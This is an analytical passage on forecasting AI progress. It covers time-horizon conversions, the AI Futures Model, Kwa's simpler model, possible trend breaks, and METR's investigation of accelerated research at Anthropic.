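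At five points per doubling, a gain of 15 points a year means the horizon doubles every four months, and a gain of 14 points means it doubles every 4.3 months. Both doubling times are a little longer than METR's latest estimate of 3.6 months. They don't independently confirm METR's estimate, because the figure of five points per doubling comes from METR's own horizons.

The same rule can be used to estimate dates. On the METR chart that Naam reproduces, Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of four hours in early 2026. A work month of 167 hours is 5.4 doublings longer. At five points per doubling, that requires a gain of 27 points, which would take 21 to 22 months at 15 points a year. Counting from the model's announcement in April 2026, AI would complete month-long tasks 80% of the time by about January 2028. The date would be September 2027 if a doubling takes four points and around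 the end of May 2028 if it takes six, so an error of one point in this rule of thumb moves the forecast by more than four months.

The number of points per doubling may not be constant. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. He found that between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI, while outside this range difficulty rises almost in proportion to the logarithm. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A rule that averages over the easy stretch will underestimate how many points later doublings require, and so predict long horizons too early.

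### The 87-hour horizon of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic published scores for Claude Mythos Preview on its own version of the index, which includes internal benchmarks and is not directly comparable with Epoch's. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* converted them into a time horizon. One of Anthropic's estimates put the score's growth in the two months since Claude Opus 4.6 at 4.28 times the earlier rate, which is equivalent to about 8.6 months of ordinary progress. At one doubling every three months, that is 2.86 doublings, which would raise the time horizon from Opus 4.6's 12 hours to 87 hours.

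The result depends heavily on the route from points to hours. The analyst also read the two scores off Anthropic's chart by eye, as roughly 153 and 161. These eight points give much shorter horizons:

| Conversion of the jump | Doublings | Horizon, starting from 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 4.28 times the earlier growth for two months, three months per doubling | 2.86 | 87 hours |
| Eight points at the earlier 15.7 a year, three months per doubling | 2.0 | 49 hours |
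| Eight points at five points per doubling | 1.6 | 36 hours |

Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* used the same index's correlation with METR's results to arrive at about 40 hours. The starting point, METR's estimate for Opus 4.6, is even less certain than the conversion. Its interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, which becomes 36 to 479 hours after 2.86 doublings.

METR itself could report only "at least 16 hours". Todd notes that the longest task in its collection took 30 hours, so METR could not have observed a horizon of either 87 or 40 hours. The 80% horizon was still within the measurable range, so the conversion can be checked against it. Todd expected about six hours, and the chart in Naam's article gives four. An overestimate of about 50% is reasonable for a method of this kind, but it is more than half a doubling.

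Later evidence makes 87 hours look far too high. GPT-6 Astra, a leading model released five months after Mythos Preview, had a horizon of about 40 hours in METR's November update. Extrapolating back from Astra at 3.6 months per doubling gives about 16 hours for April. The task collections differ, and Mythos Preview may have been ahead of the trend, but 87 hours would be more than twice Astra's horizon.

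Mythos Preview also looks less exceptional on Epoch's scale. Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* cites a graph by Naam on which the model is "not actually far off trend". Todd reports an outside estimate of about 161 points, and Epoch's trend line was between 159 and 160 in early April. Todd adds that 161 is probably slightly too high, because Anthropic assigned 130 points to a later, stronger version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet than Epoch does. If GPT-5 stays at 150, the 20 points between the two models cover a smaller gap in ability, which exaggerates every later gain.

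Forecasting AI Futures called the numbers extremely uncertain and said the jump was probably an outlier. It still calculated that a horizon doubling every month from 87 hours would reach 11,136 hours, more than five work years, by the end of 2026. Starting from 16 hours, the same calculation gives about one work year.

### What the points measure

The index is much less noisy than the time horizon. Epoch's 90% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 153.3 to 156.6 points, which is less than one doubling of the time horizon at five points per doubling. METR's interval for the same model spans 3.7 doublings. The index's precision makes it easier to see whether progress is speeding up or slowing down, but it is lost when points are converted to hours, because the conversion was calibrated on METR's much noisier measurements. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026)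 describes a further change intended to give the index better-justified uncertainty estimates.

It also does not carry over to research work. Naam compares horizons converted from index scores with the length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time inside AI companies. The converted horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's real tasks and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is five doublings, or 25 index points, which take 20 months to gain at 15 points a year. Measuring this gap requires data on real work as well as benchmark scores.

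A single score also doesn't show which skills are improving. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves locating photographs. Coding presumably matters more than locating photographs for automating AI research, so Todd would give more weight to Anthropic's index, which he guesses contains more coding and long computer tasks, than to Epoch's, where he thinks mathematics drives more of the progress at the top. The weights within an index are also partly accidental, since a benchmark split into two similar halves would count twice.

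The straight line in the index partly reflects the choice of scale. In Epoch's equation, equal steps in capability are equal steps in the logarithm of the odds of success on a given benchmark. The data don't show that the step from 130 to 140 is as large an advance in ability as the step from 150 to 160. Stretching the upper part of the scale and adjusting the S-curve to match would bend the trend upwards without changing any predicted benchmark score. Ho and colleagues did not force the line to be straight, because they gave their model no information about dates or computing power. A steady slope is useful for predicting next year's scores, but it can't show whether time horizons grow exponentially or superexponentially. If long tasks mostly require skills that AI has already learned on shorter ones, each further doubling of the time horizon will take fewer index points, and horizons will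 grow superexponentially while the index keeps rising in a straight line.

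## Models that convert a trend into a date for automated research

A line fitted to time horizons or index points shows how fast capabilities have grown, but not what drives the growth. Extending the line gives the same forecast whether AI companies stop buying chips or AI systems take over most of the research. Simulation models are meant to capture such effects. The modeller supplies forecasts of computing power and research labour, an equation for the progress they produce, and a curve for the share of research work that AI can do at each level of capability. As that share grows, research speeds up, which raises capability and increases the share further. To get a date, the modeller must also set a threshold for automated research, such as a required time horizon.

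The best-known model of this kind is the *AI Futures Model*, which the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, presented at the end of December 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the group after leaving OpenAI in 2024, and his colleague Eli Lifland each run the model with their own estimates. Brendan Halstead added a third set in August 2026.

### From a required horizon to an automated coder

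The model measures capability in effective compute, which is the computing power that goes into training an AI system multiplied by the efficiency of its software. If better software lets a company train an equally good system with a fifth of the chips, effective compute has risen fivefold. The calculation has five steps:

1. METR's measurements link effective compute to time horizons. The forecaster estimates the current doubling time and whether later doublings will be easier or harder.
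2. Extending this link to the required horizon gives the effective compute at which the automated coder arrives.
3. That level determines an S-shaped curve for the share of coding tasks AI can do. The curve levels off at 105%, so AI can do all coding tasks at some finite level. Before then, the tasks that still need humans hold up the rest.
4. Coding labour, human and artificial, combines with computing power for experiments to improve the software. Better software raises effective compute, which automates more coding.
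5. Research taste, the judgement of which experiments are worth running, improves with effective compute too. It matters most after the automated coder arrives, when coding no longer limits progress.

In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, Thomas Kwa counted 33 parameters in the AI Futures Project's model. Measurements determine only some of them. The required time horizon is a personal estimate, which in December 2025 Kokotajlo put at three years and Lifland at about 125. These estimates differ by 5.4 doublings, or about two and a half years at the 5.5-month doubling time both then assumed. In the comments on the model, a reader suggested that AI systems with better tools than METR's basic scaffold could manage with a shorter horizon. Lifland agreed that this could justify lowering the requirement a bit, but he had not thought the effect important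 enough to estimate.

The forecasters also adjust the model's results by hand. Lifland moves his dates later to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. His experience with the earlier timelines model behind *AI 2027* gives him some reason to do this. That model predicted December 2028 for a milestone slightly stronger than the automated coder, while he forecast 2030, which he now thinks looks more accurate.

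### Superexponential growth

Suppose the next doubling of the time horizon takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The time needed for *n* doublings is

*T*(*n*) = 4 × (1 − 0.9^*n*) / (1 − 0.9) = 40 × (1 − 0.9^*n*) months

As *n* grows, 0.9^*n* approaches zero and *T*(*n*) approaches 40 months. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into 40 months, after which the time horizon is infinite. The table shows how this affects forecasts that start from a horizon of 40 hours.

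| Required horizon | Every doubling takes 4 months | Each takes 5% less | Each takes 10% less |
|---|---|---|---|
| One work year | 23 months | 20 months | 18 months |
| Ten work years | 36 months | 29 months | 24 months |
| 125 work years | 50 months | 38 months | 29 months |
| Infinite | never | 80 months | 40 months |

The shape of the curve hardly affects the date if the required horizon is one work year, but it moves the date by almost two years if the required horizon is 125 work years. Changing the shape can also have the same effect on the date as changing the required horizon. At a constant four months per doubling, the horizon reaches a little over three work years in 29 months. A forecaster who requires three work years and expects a constant doubling time will therefore arrive at about the same date as one who requires 125 and expects each doubling to take 10% less time than the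 last.

Kokotajlo and Lifland expect superexponential growth because they think AI will eventually outperform humans on tasks of every length. No finite time horizon describes such a system, so the horizon must become infinite at some date. Kokotajlo illustrates this with a toy model. Draw a line for how much a person achieves in a given time and another for an AI system. The AI starts ahead but gains less from each extra hour, so the lines cross, and the crossing point is its time horizon:

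horizon = AI's head start / (human gain per hour − AI's gain per hour)

If the difference in the denominator starts at eight units and falls by one unit a month, the horizon doubles after four months, again after two more, and again after one more. It becomes infinite at eight months. But if the difference shrinks by the same percentage every month, it never reaches zero and the horizon grows exponentially. The toy model shows what would follow if AI came to use extra time as well as people do, but it gives no reason to expect this by any particular date.

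A physicist objected in the comments that an AI doesn't need an infinite horizon to be superhuman. Someone who spends a quarter of a 40-year career writing software does ten years of it, so an AI that reliably completes ten-year tasks exceeds what any one person can do. Chess programs have kept improving for years since overtaking people, but their measured strength has not become infinite. Another reader replied that a mouse could not do some human tasks in any amount of time, and that AI might one day have the same advantage over people. Kokotajlo said the physicist's alternative, exponential growth with a lower required horizon, was reasonable and that users can set the model up that way.

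The earlier *AI 2027* timelines model also drew criticism for its superexponential curves, which make the date depend so little on the current horizon that measuring that horizon can't do much to support the forecast. With a required horizon of 125 work years, starting from one minute instead of 40 hours delays the crossing by 45 months if every doubling takes four months, but by only seven months if each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. One of the modellers accepted some of the criticisms and agreed to change the write-up.

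Past data could in principle show how quickly the doublings are shortening. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the horizon rose from 3.5 minutes to about 40 hours, or 9.4 doublings in just under 42 months. If each doubling was shorter than the last by a constant percentage, that percentage depends on how long the next one will take:

| Next doubling | Shortening per doubling that fits | Horizon becomes infinite |
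|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2% | about 2044 |
| 3.6 months | 4% | 2034 |
| 3 months | 7% | 2030 |

If the next doubling took 4.5 months, doubling times would not be shortening, since past doublings took 4.4 months on average. All of these values lie within the range of recent estimates, and the two horizons come from different task collections, so the data can't show which value is right. Kwa found the same sensitivity in the AI Futures Model, where the corresponding parameter sets how much less effective compute each doubling requires than the one before. Changing it could move the date of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. He suspects that time horizons are too poorly defined to estimate the parameter precisely.

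### How the forecasts moved

The table gives the forecasters' own medians, the dates by which each of them thought there was a 50% chance that the milestone would have been reached. The superhuman AI researcher, a later milestone than the automated coder, is reached when a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than have the best human researchers without AI.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
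|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | late 2029 | early 2032 | – |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | end of 2028 | about 2030 | – |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 | 2027 |

The December 2025 model put full coding automation about three to five years later than the *AI 2027* timelines model had. Much of the delay came from the group now expecting AI to speed up research less before it could do all the coding. *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (一色, 2026), a Japanese trade press article, reported the headline dates as May 2031 for the automated coder and July 2034 for superintelligence. The website then used Lifland's parameters by default. In January 2026 the group switched the default to Kokotajlo's to reduce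 public confusion, and *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) discusses the change. Kokotajlo's median was more than a year before the old headline date, so readers who followed only the headline could easily have mistaken the switch for a new forecast.

In April 2026, Kokotajlo changed two important inputs, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). He cut the current doubling time from 5.5 months to four, mainly because METR's new task collection showed faster growth and the latest models continued the fast trend. He also cut the required horizon, at 80% success, from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The first change rests mostly on measurements, while the second is a judgement about how good an AI coder has to be.

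The crossing-date formula gives a rough idea of how much each change mattered. METR's first estimate of Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was 63 minutes, which is 12.5 doublings short of three work years and 10.9 short of one. With constant doubling times, the two changes together bring the date forward by 25 months. The new doubling time accounts for 16 to 19 of those months, depending on which change is applied first. Kokotajlo's median moved by less, about a year and a half, because the full model includes superexponential growth and other effects. Lifland's median moved about as far after he cut his doubling time to 4.5 months, and the update mentions no cut in his required horizon. This also suggests that faster measured growth caused most of the shift.

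**August 2026.** The group had become less confident that time horizons could determine when the automated coder would arrive. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, write that it's unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to that milestone. They added two other ways of setting the effective compute it requires. The first uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of one means no help at all, so they extrapolate the uplift minus one. Kokotajlo assumed a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for the automated coder:

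5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) = 21 months, or May 2028

The required uplift is less of a problem than the required time horizon, but current uplift is harder to measure. In a survey, Anthropic employees put their uplift at 4, which would bring the date forward to September 2027. Kokotajlo's lower bound of 1.04, from a METR study of developers, would delay it to spring 2030.

The second new method uses revenue. The leading AI company's revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch's index. The forecasters extend that relation to the revenue they would expect of a company that has just built an automated coder. That revenue is unknown and depends on profit margins and on how much computing power the company uses to serve customers.

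The August update changed the methods more than the evidence, and the medians moved less than they had in April. The forecasters also agreed to assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible, with no government slowdown. Only some had assumed this before, so the August dates are harder to compare with the earlier ones. The uncertainty remained very large. Lifland's central 80% interval for the automated coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070, and Kokotajlo's from January 2027 to April 2030.

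**November 2026.** The next change came from METR's report on Anthropic. Four researchers spent 11 weeks at the company for the report, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). METR estimated that the pace of progress had doubled, with about 80% of the gain due to AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converts that estimate into a research speed-up of 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

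They then dated the superhuman AI researcher in several ways:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extrapolation of AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in the speed-up gained per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
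| Self-reported gains in staff productivity | mid-2028 |

For the first row, Lifland and colleagues left the August model's parameters unchanged and discarded every run that didn't match METR's estimate. The remaining runs typically assume that AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 gives a later date, because the speed-up grows more slowly in the runs that meet both conditions. Filtering is a sensible way to update a model if some of its runs are close to reality. If almost all the runs fail, the model may be missing something, and the surviving runs may match for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues looked for an explanation but reached no firm conclusion.

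The result also depends on treating a very uncertain estimate as exact. The factor of 1.7 comes from attributing 80% of a doubling to AI on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). The same calculation for 1.3, the lower end of METR's range, gives only 1.2, which would have been much less surprising. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

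Others moved in the same direction, but less far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Lifland and colleagues also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that METR studied only AI research, so its findings shouldn't persuade anyone who thinks progress in other fields will have to wait for data that AI companies can't produce themselves.

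### A model with eight parameters

Kwa published his simpler alternative in February 2026. It doesn't use time horizons or model research taste separately, and it has two main equations:

d*S*/d*t* = (*L* / (1 − *f*))^*α* × *C*^*ζ* × *S*^(1 − *β*)

*f* = σ(*v* × (log(*C* × *S*) − log *E*))

The first equation gives the speed of software progress. *S* is the efficiency of the software, *L* is human labour, *C* is computing power and *f* is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so when AI can do half of all research tasks, each remaining task gets twice as much human labour. When AI can do 99%, each remaining task gets 100 times as much. The exponents *α* and *ζ* set how much labour and computing power contribute, and a higher *β* means further improvements become harder to find.

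The second equation converts effective compute, *C* × *S*, into the share of tasks that AI can do. This share rises with effective compute but never reaches 100%. *E* is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks, and *v* sets how quickly the share rises.

Kwa calls his inputs educated guesses. He assumes that AI could do 25 to 50% of AI research in January 2026 and that software efficiency was then growing fivefold a year. In his model, computing power grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly after that. Human labour doubles every year until 2029 and then grows by 10% a year. Raising the automated share from 50% to 73% takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute.

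A simplified calculation roughly reproduces Kwa's median date. With the middle values for automation, going from 37.5% to 99% takes about two million times as much effective compute. At the initial growth rate of 13-fold a year (5 × 2.6), that would take 5.7 years, until September 2031. Kwa's median is later, in 2032, because the slowing growth in computing power and the gradually increasing difficulty of software progress together outweigh the help from AI. By 2035, research output in most of his simulations is 300 to 3,000 times its starting level.

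The date depends most on *v* and *β*, and the relative weight of labour and computing power has little effect. Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. In his model, the date is later only if automation is slow and difficulty also rises steeply.

That conclusion is overconfident. Kwa draws each parameter independently from a range with fixed ends, so values outside his guesses never occur and two unfavourable values rarely occur together. In reality they might well occur together, because if the last research tasks depend on judgement that AI is slow to learn, both automation and software progress could slow. Kwa spent about 15 hours on the model and puts little weight on the exact date. He also doubts that anyone can test it on the past, because AI did very little AI research before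 2025. The AI Futures Model gave Halstead a probability of nearly 90% that the automated coder would arrive by January 2035, which he also thought overconfident and lowered to 80%.

Kwa's equations also make METR's November estimate look extraordinary. With the middle value of *α*, about 0.21, extra labour alone speeds up software progress by a factor of 1.7 only if each remaining task gets 12 times as much labour, which means AI is doing about 92% of research tasks. The January figure was between 25% and 50%. Even the highest *α* in Kwa's range requires 78%. Computing power has a much larger exponent, so 2.2 times the amount provided by its usual growth would have the same effect. This fits Tadepalli's view that extra computing power for experiments is a likely driver of the acceleration. If he is right, filtering the AI Futures Model for a speed-up of 1.7 from AI selects the wrong runs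 and gives dates that are too early. If METR is right that AI caused the speed-up, AI's research taste must have improved a great deal, or Kwa gives labour too little weight.

### What agreement between models is worth

In August, Kokotajlo got nearly the same date for the automated coder from time horizons, coding uplift and revenue. He took the agreement as some reason for more confidence, since he had guessed the parameters without calculating the results. But all three methods feed into one model and share its forecasts of computing power and labour, and the same people chose their inputs. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its forecasters may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, and that Lifland saw the results of the simple uplift model before he set his uplift parameters.

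Such agreement is weaker evidence when the methods share errors. Suppose each of three methods has a typical error of 12 months. If the errors are independent, the average of the three has a typical error of about seven months. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average still has a typical error of about 11 months. Nobody has measured the correlation between these methods, but it is probably high because they share inputs.

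Forecasts from different organisations also share methods and assumptions. Naam points out that many of the famous charts of a coming AI takeoff use METR's time horizons or the same idea. Kwa leaves time horizons out of his equations, but he based his model on the AI Futures Model and took many of his guesses from other forecasters' models. The similar results are useful because they show that the forecast holds up when the AI Futures Model, which has 33 parameters, is drastically simplified, but they don't make the shared assumptions much more likely to be true. The November methods have even more in common, because several start from METR's estimate for a single company and others use Anthropic's own figures.

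Disagreement between forecasters is easier to interpret when they use the same model and data. In August, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median forecasts for the automated coder were 26 months apart. That gap comes entirely from their judgement, and better measurements of time horizons would not necessarily close it.

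## Trend breaks: compute, training methods and AI-assisted research

The crossing-date formula and the simulation models both use a recent growth rate. A trend break, meaning a lasting change in that rate, makes the predicted date wrong, and the error is largest for distant thresholds. Growth could slow if AI companies run short of computing power, use up the gains from a new training method, or decide to slow down. It could speed up if AI does more of the research.

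### Why breaks are hard to recognise

METR now thinks that Anthropic's progress sped up around October 2025, but it published that finding more than a year later. In the spring of 2026, Todd looked for an acceleration and concluded that it was too early to tell. At 50% success, Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was slightly above the trend but well within the trend's confidence interval. At 80%, it was on the trend or just below it. Claude Mythos Preview seemed to be ahead of the trend, but a single model hardly changes the best estimate of a growth rate.

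Shortly after a break, the old and new trends are still close together. If the doubling time falls from seven months to three and a half, the new trend takes seven months to get one doubling ahead of the old one. The measurement error for one model can be larger than that. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours and 49 minutes, with an upper limit of over 20 hours, about two doublings higher. METR thought this limit was probably noise from limited test data, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. With an error that large, a model would have to come out 14 months after the break to stand out clearly. After a smaller break that makes growth only 1.3 times as fast, the trends take almost two years to separate by one doubling.

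Averaging over several models reduces random errors, but few models set records in any one year, and some errors affect them all. If the newest tasks are unusually easy for AI, every new model will score too high, which looks like faster growth. Growth can also appear to continue at one success rate and stall at another. Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was the longest METR had measured, but its 80% horizon of 27 minutes was about the same as that of older models.

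Analysts can also choose where to put the break. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate keeps that rate only if the analyst picks the date before looking at the data. If an analyst tried ten dates and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 40% (1 − 0.95^10). Neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the true figure is lower but still well above 5%. It is safer to base the date on an event outside the series, such as the release of the first reasoning models, and then check whether later models follow the new line.

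### Slower growth in computing power

Companies have bought rapidly increasing amounts of computing power, and they may not be able to keep up that pace. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what a slowdown would do to time horizons. Their model has two equations:

*Y* = *F*(*A* × *C*)

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1 − *β*) × *E*^*λ*

In the first equation, the time horizon *Y* depends on training compute *C* multiplied by algorithmic efficiency *A*. The second equation gives how fast algorithms improve, which rises with *E*, the compute used for experiments. A higher *β* means new ideas get harder to find more quickly.

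Dividing the second equation by *A* shows that the growth rate of *A* is proportional to *E*^*λ*/*A*^*β*. If experimental compute grows steadily, the growth of the algorithms settles at *λ*/*β* times that rate. If they grew more slowly, the fraction would rise and speed them up, and if they grew faster, it would fall and slow them down. Whitfill and colleagues assume that companies split their research computing power between training and experiments in constant proportions, so both grow at the same rate *g*. The horizon then grows at the rate

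growth of *Y* = *ε* × (1 + *λ*/*β*) × *g*

where *ε* is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%. From 2019 to 2025, time horizons and research compute both grew at roughly constant rates. According to the equation, *ε* must then have been constant too. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of computing power halves the growth rate of the horizon, and so doubles the doubling time.

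Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's spending projections up to 2030, in which computing power grows at about the past rate until around 2028 and more slowly afterwards. In their forecast, the 50% horizon reaches one work month in 2033, instead of 2029 on the simple trend. The 80% horizon reaches that length seven years later than on the simple trend. This delay is longer because the 80% horizon is shorter than the 50% horizon, so it has more doublings left when the slowdown starts.

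These delays show roughly how severe the slowdown is. The 80% horizon was 2 to 2.6 doublings behind the 50% horizon in the 2025 data, and it reaches a work month about three years later than if the slowdown delayed both equally. Each doubling after the slowdown begins therefore takes about 14 to 18 months longer than before, or around two years instead of seven months.

A slowdown of that size would delay the nearer thresholds less today, because time horizons have grown faster than Whitfill and colleagues assumed. The table starts from GPT-6 Astra's 40-hour horizon and assumes that growth slows to a third of its previous rate at the beginning of 2028.

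| Required horizon | Doubling every 3.6 months until 2028 | Doubling every 7 months until 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| One work month | no delay | no delay |
| One work year | 9 months later: February 2029 | 47 months later: November 2033 |
| Ten work years | 33 months later: early 2032 | 94 months later: September 2039 |

At either rate, AI reaches the work-month horizon before 2028. The slowdown has a large effect on when AI reaches a horizon of ten work years, even at the fast rate. A forecaster who thinks automating AI research requires a very long horizon therefore needs a forecast of chip purchases as much as a good measurement of the current horizon.

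Whitfill and colleagues tested part of the model on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. The models in each family differ in training compute but use the same algorithms, so the logarithm of the horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, at the same slope in both families. After allowing for differences between model families and benchmarks, a single slope explained 91% of the remaining variation in the 30 data points. Correcting for models that had too little training data for their size raised this to 95%. But the points covered only two families, most of the horizons were estimated from benchmark scores, and growth levelled off somewhat at the top. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the test decisive, and it didn't cover the second equation, which links experiments to better algorithms.

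Whitfill and colleagues leave researchers out of that equation. They assume that computing power for experiments is the only constraint on algorithmic progress, which rules out a software-only feedback loop in which AI researchers keep improving algorithms without more chips. In an appendix, they add human labour to the equation. If hiring slows at the same rate as growth in computing power, which they find plausible, the compute slowdown has the same effect as in the original equation. But if AI systems do an increasing share of the research, research labour could grow faster while growth in computing power slows, and the delays would shrink.

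The model also does not easily explain the faster growth of time horizons since 2024. In its data, OpenAI's research compute grew at a steady rate up to 2025, so under the model horizons should have grown steadily too. Either something other than compute has become important, or the faster growth is temporary.

### Temporary gains from reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning could explain a temporary boost in AI progress. In this stage of training, a model tries many problems and the training process rewards successful attempts. It was central to the reasoning models that appeared in 2024, and companies could expand it very quickly because they had previously spent little on it.

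Suppose a company's total training compute triples every year, and the share used for reinforcement learning rises from 1% to 10% in the first year and to 50% in the second. Compute for reinforcement learning then grows thirtyfold in the first year and fifteenfold in the second. After that the share can at most double, so this compute will soon be able to grow only as fast as the total, threefold a year. If capability depends strongly on reinforcement learning, it will grow unusually fast for two years and then return to roughly its old rate. A forecaster who extrapolated from those two years would predict a date for the automation of AI research that is much too early.

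The argument is sound, but it doesn't establish when the boost will end, and companies rarely publish how they divide their computing power. The evidence so far doesn't show the boost ending. METR's November update, which includes models from September 2026, gives a doubling time of 3.6 months. If companies had run out of room to shift computing power to reinforcement learning in 2025, growth would already have slowed. Reinforcement learning may explain only part of the faster growth, since models without the new reasoning training also seem to have improved faster from mid-2024.

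### Slowing down on purpose

A company can also choose to develop AI more slowly or pause training altogether, and curves fitted to past models don't account for such a decision. In an essay of 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

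If all leading companies stopped training for three months and then continued as before, every predicted date would be three months later. If only one of them stopped, the date for the industry might hardly change. A lasting agreement on a slower pace would instead lengthen the doubling time.

Such a slowdown could also be hard to identify on a chart. METR dates models by public release, so a company that waits six months to release a finished model will appear to have slowed down even if its research hasn't. Delayed releases can also hide an acceleration, and METR's investigation of Anthropic includes an example.

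### METR's investigation of Anthropic

METR had access to Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its findings on 5 November. The data included benchmark scores of unreleased models, the training compute used in different areas, the past efficiency of algorithms, staff numbers, the amount of code written and spending on AI agents. METR also conducted about 15 interviews with key staff. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive. Boston 25 News reports that METR takes no payment from AI companies but receives access to their models and free usage.

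The main published evidence is Anthropic's own capability index, on which the company's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's overall estimate of a doubling by October 2026 applies to well-specified tasks and uses March 2024 to October 2025 as the baseline. In the passage Zvi quotes, METR says it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3. This wider range is a judgement based on all the evidence, whereas the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the statistical uncertainty in the index.

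Unreleased models made the acceleration easier to see. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October, according to The Indian Express. Its technical report on Haiku 5.5 had given a speed-up of 1.7, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes the new models. Zvi notes that with the public models alone, one can still argue that Mythos was a one-time jump and the rate of progress hasn't changed. METR also published a review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's August risk report. Boston 25 News reports that METR compared the public report with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public version understated the acceleration.

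METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster, so compute can't explain the change. Its best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, but it thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. The staff's estimates are much higher. In informal Slack polls, users of the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

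Anthropic redacted much more than the reasoning behind the 80% figure. It had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative from a report of about 100 pages. METR could say only that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's conclusions depended on the redacted material, which they did. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give away commercial secrets and show competitors how to go faster.

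According to Zvi, one reason to take METR's judgement seriously is that its team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

### Other explanations for the acceleration

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks part of the apparent acceleration is a single jump. Claude Mythos Preview came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and such runs usually bring a one-off gain in ability. Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours reports that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before if the analysis allows for this gain.

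A rough calculation shows that Ord's figure is plausible. Mythos scored about eight points more than Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier. At the previous rate of 15.7 points a year, two months would have brought 2.6 points, so the extra gain was about 5.4. Over a year, this adds about a third to the previous growth rate. A straight line fitted through evenly spaced models can exaggerate a jump in the middle of the year by up to half. Removing the extra gain would therefore reduce the speed-up from 1.9 to between 1.4 and 1.6. The scores are approximate readings from a chart, and treating the entire extra gain as one-off is a strong assumption, since AI assistance may have produced some of it.

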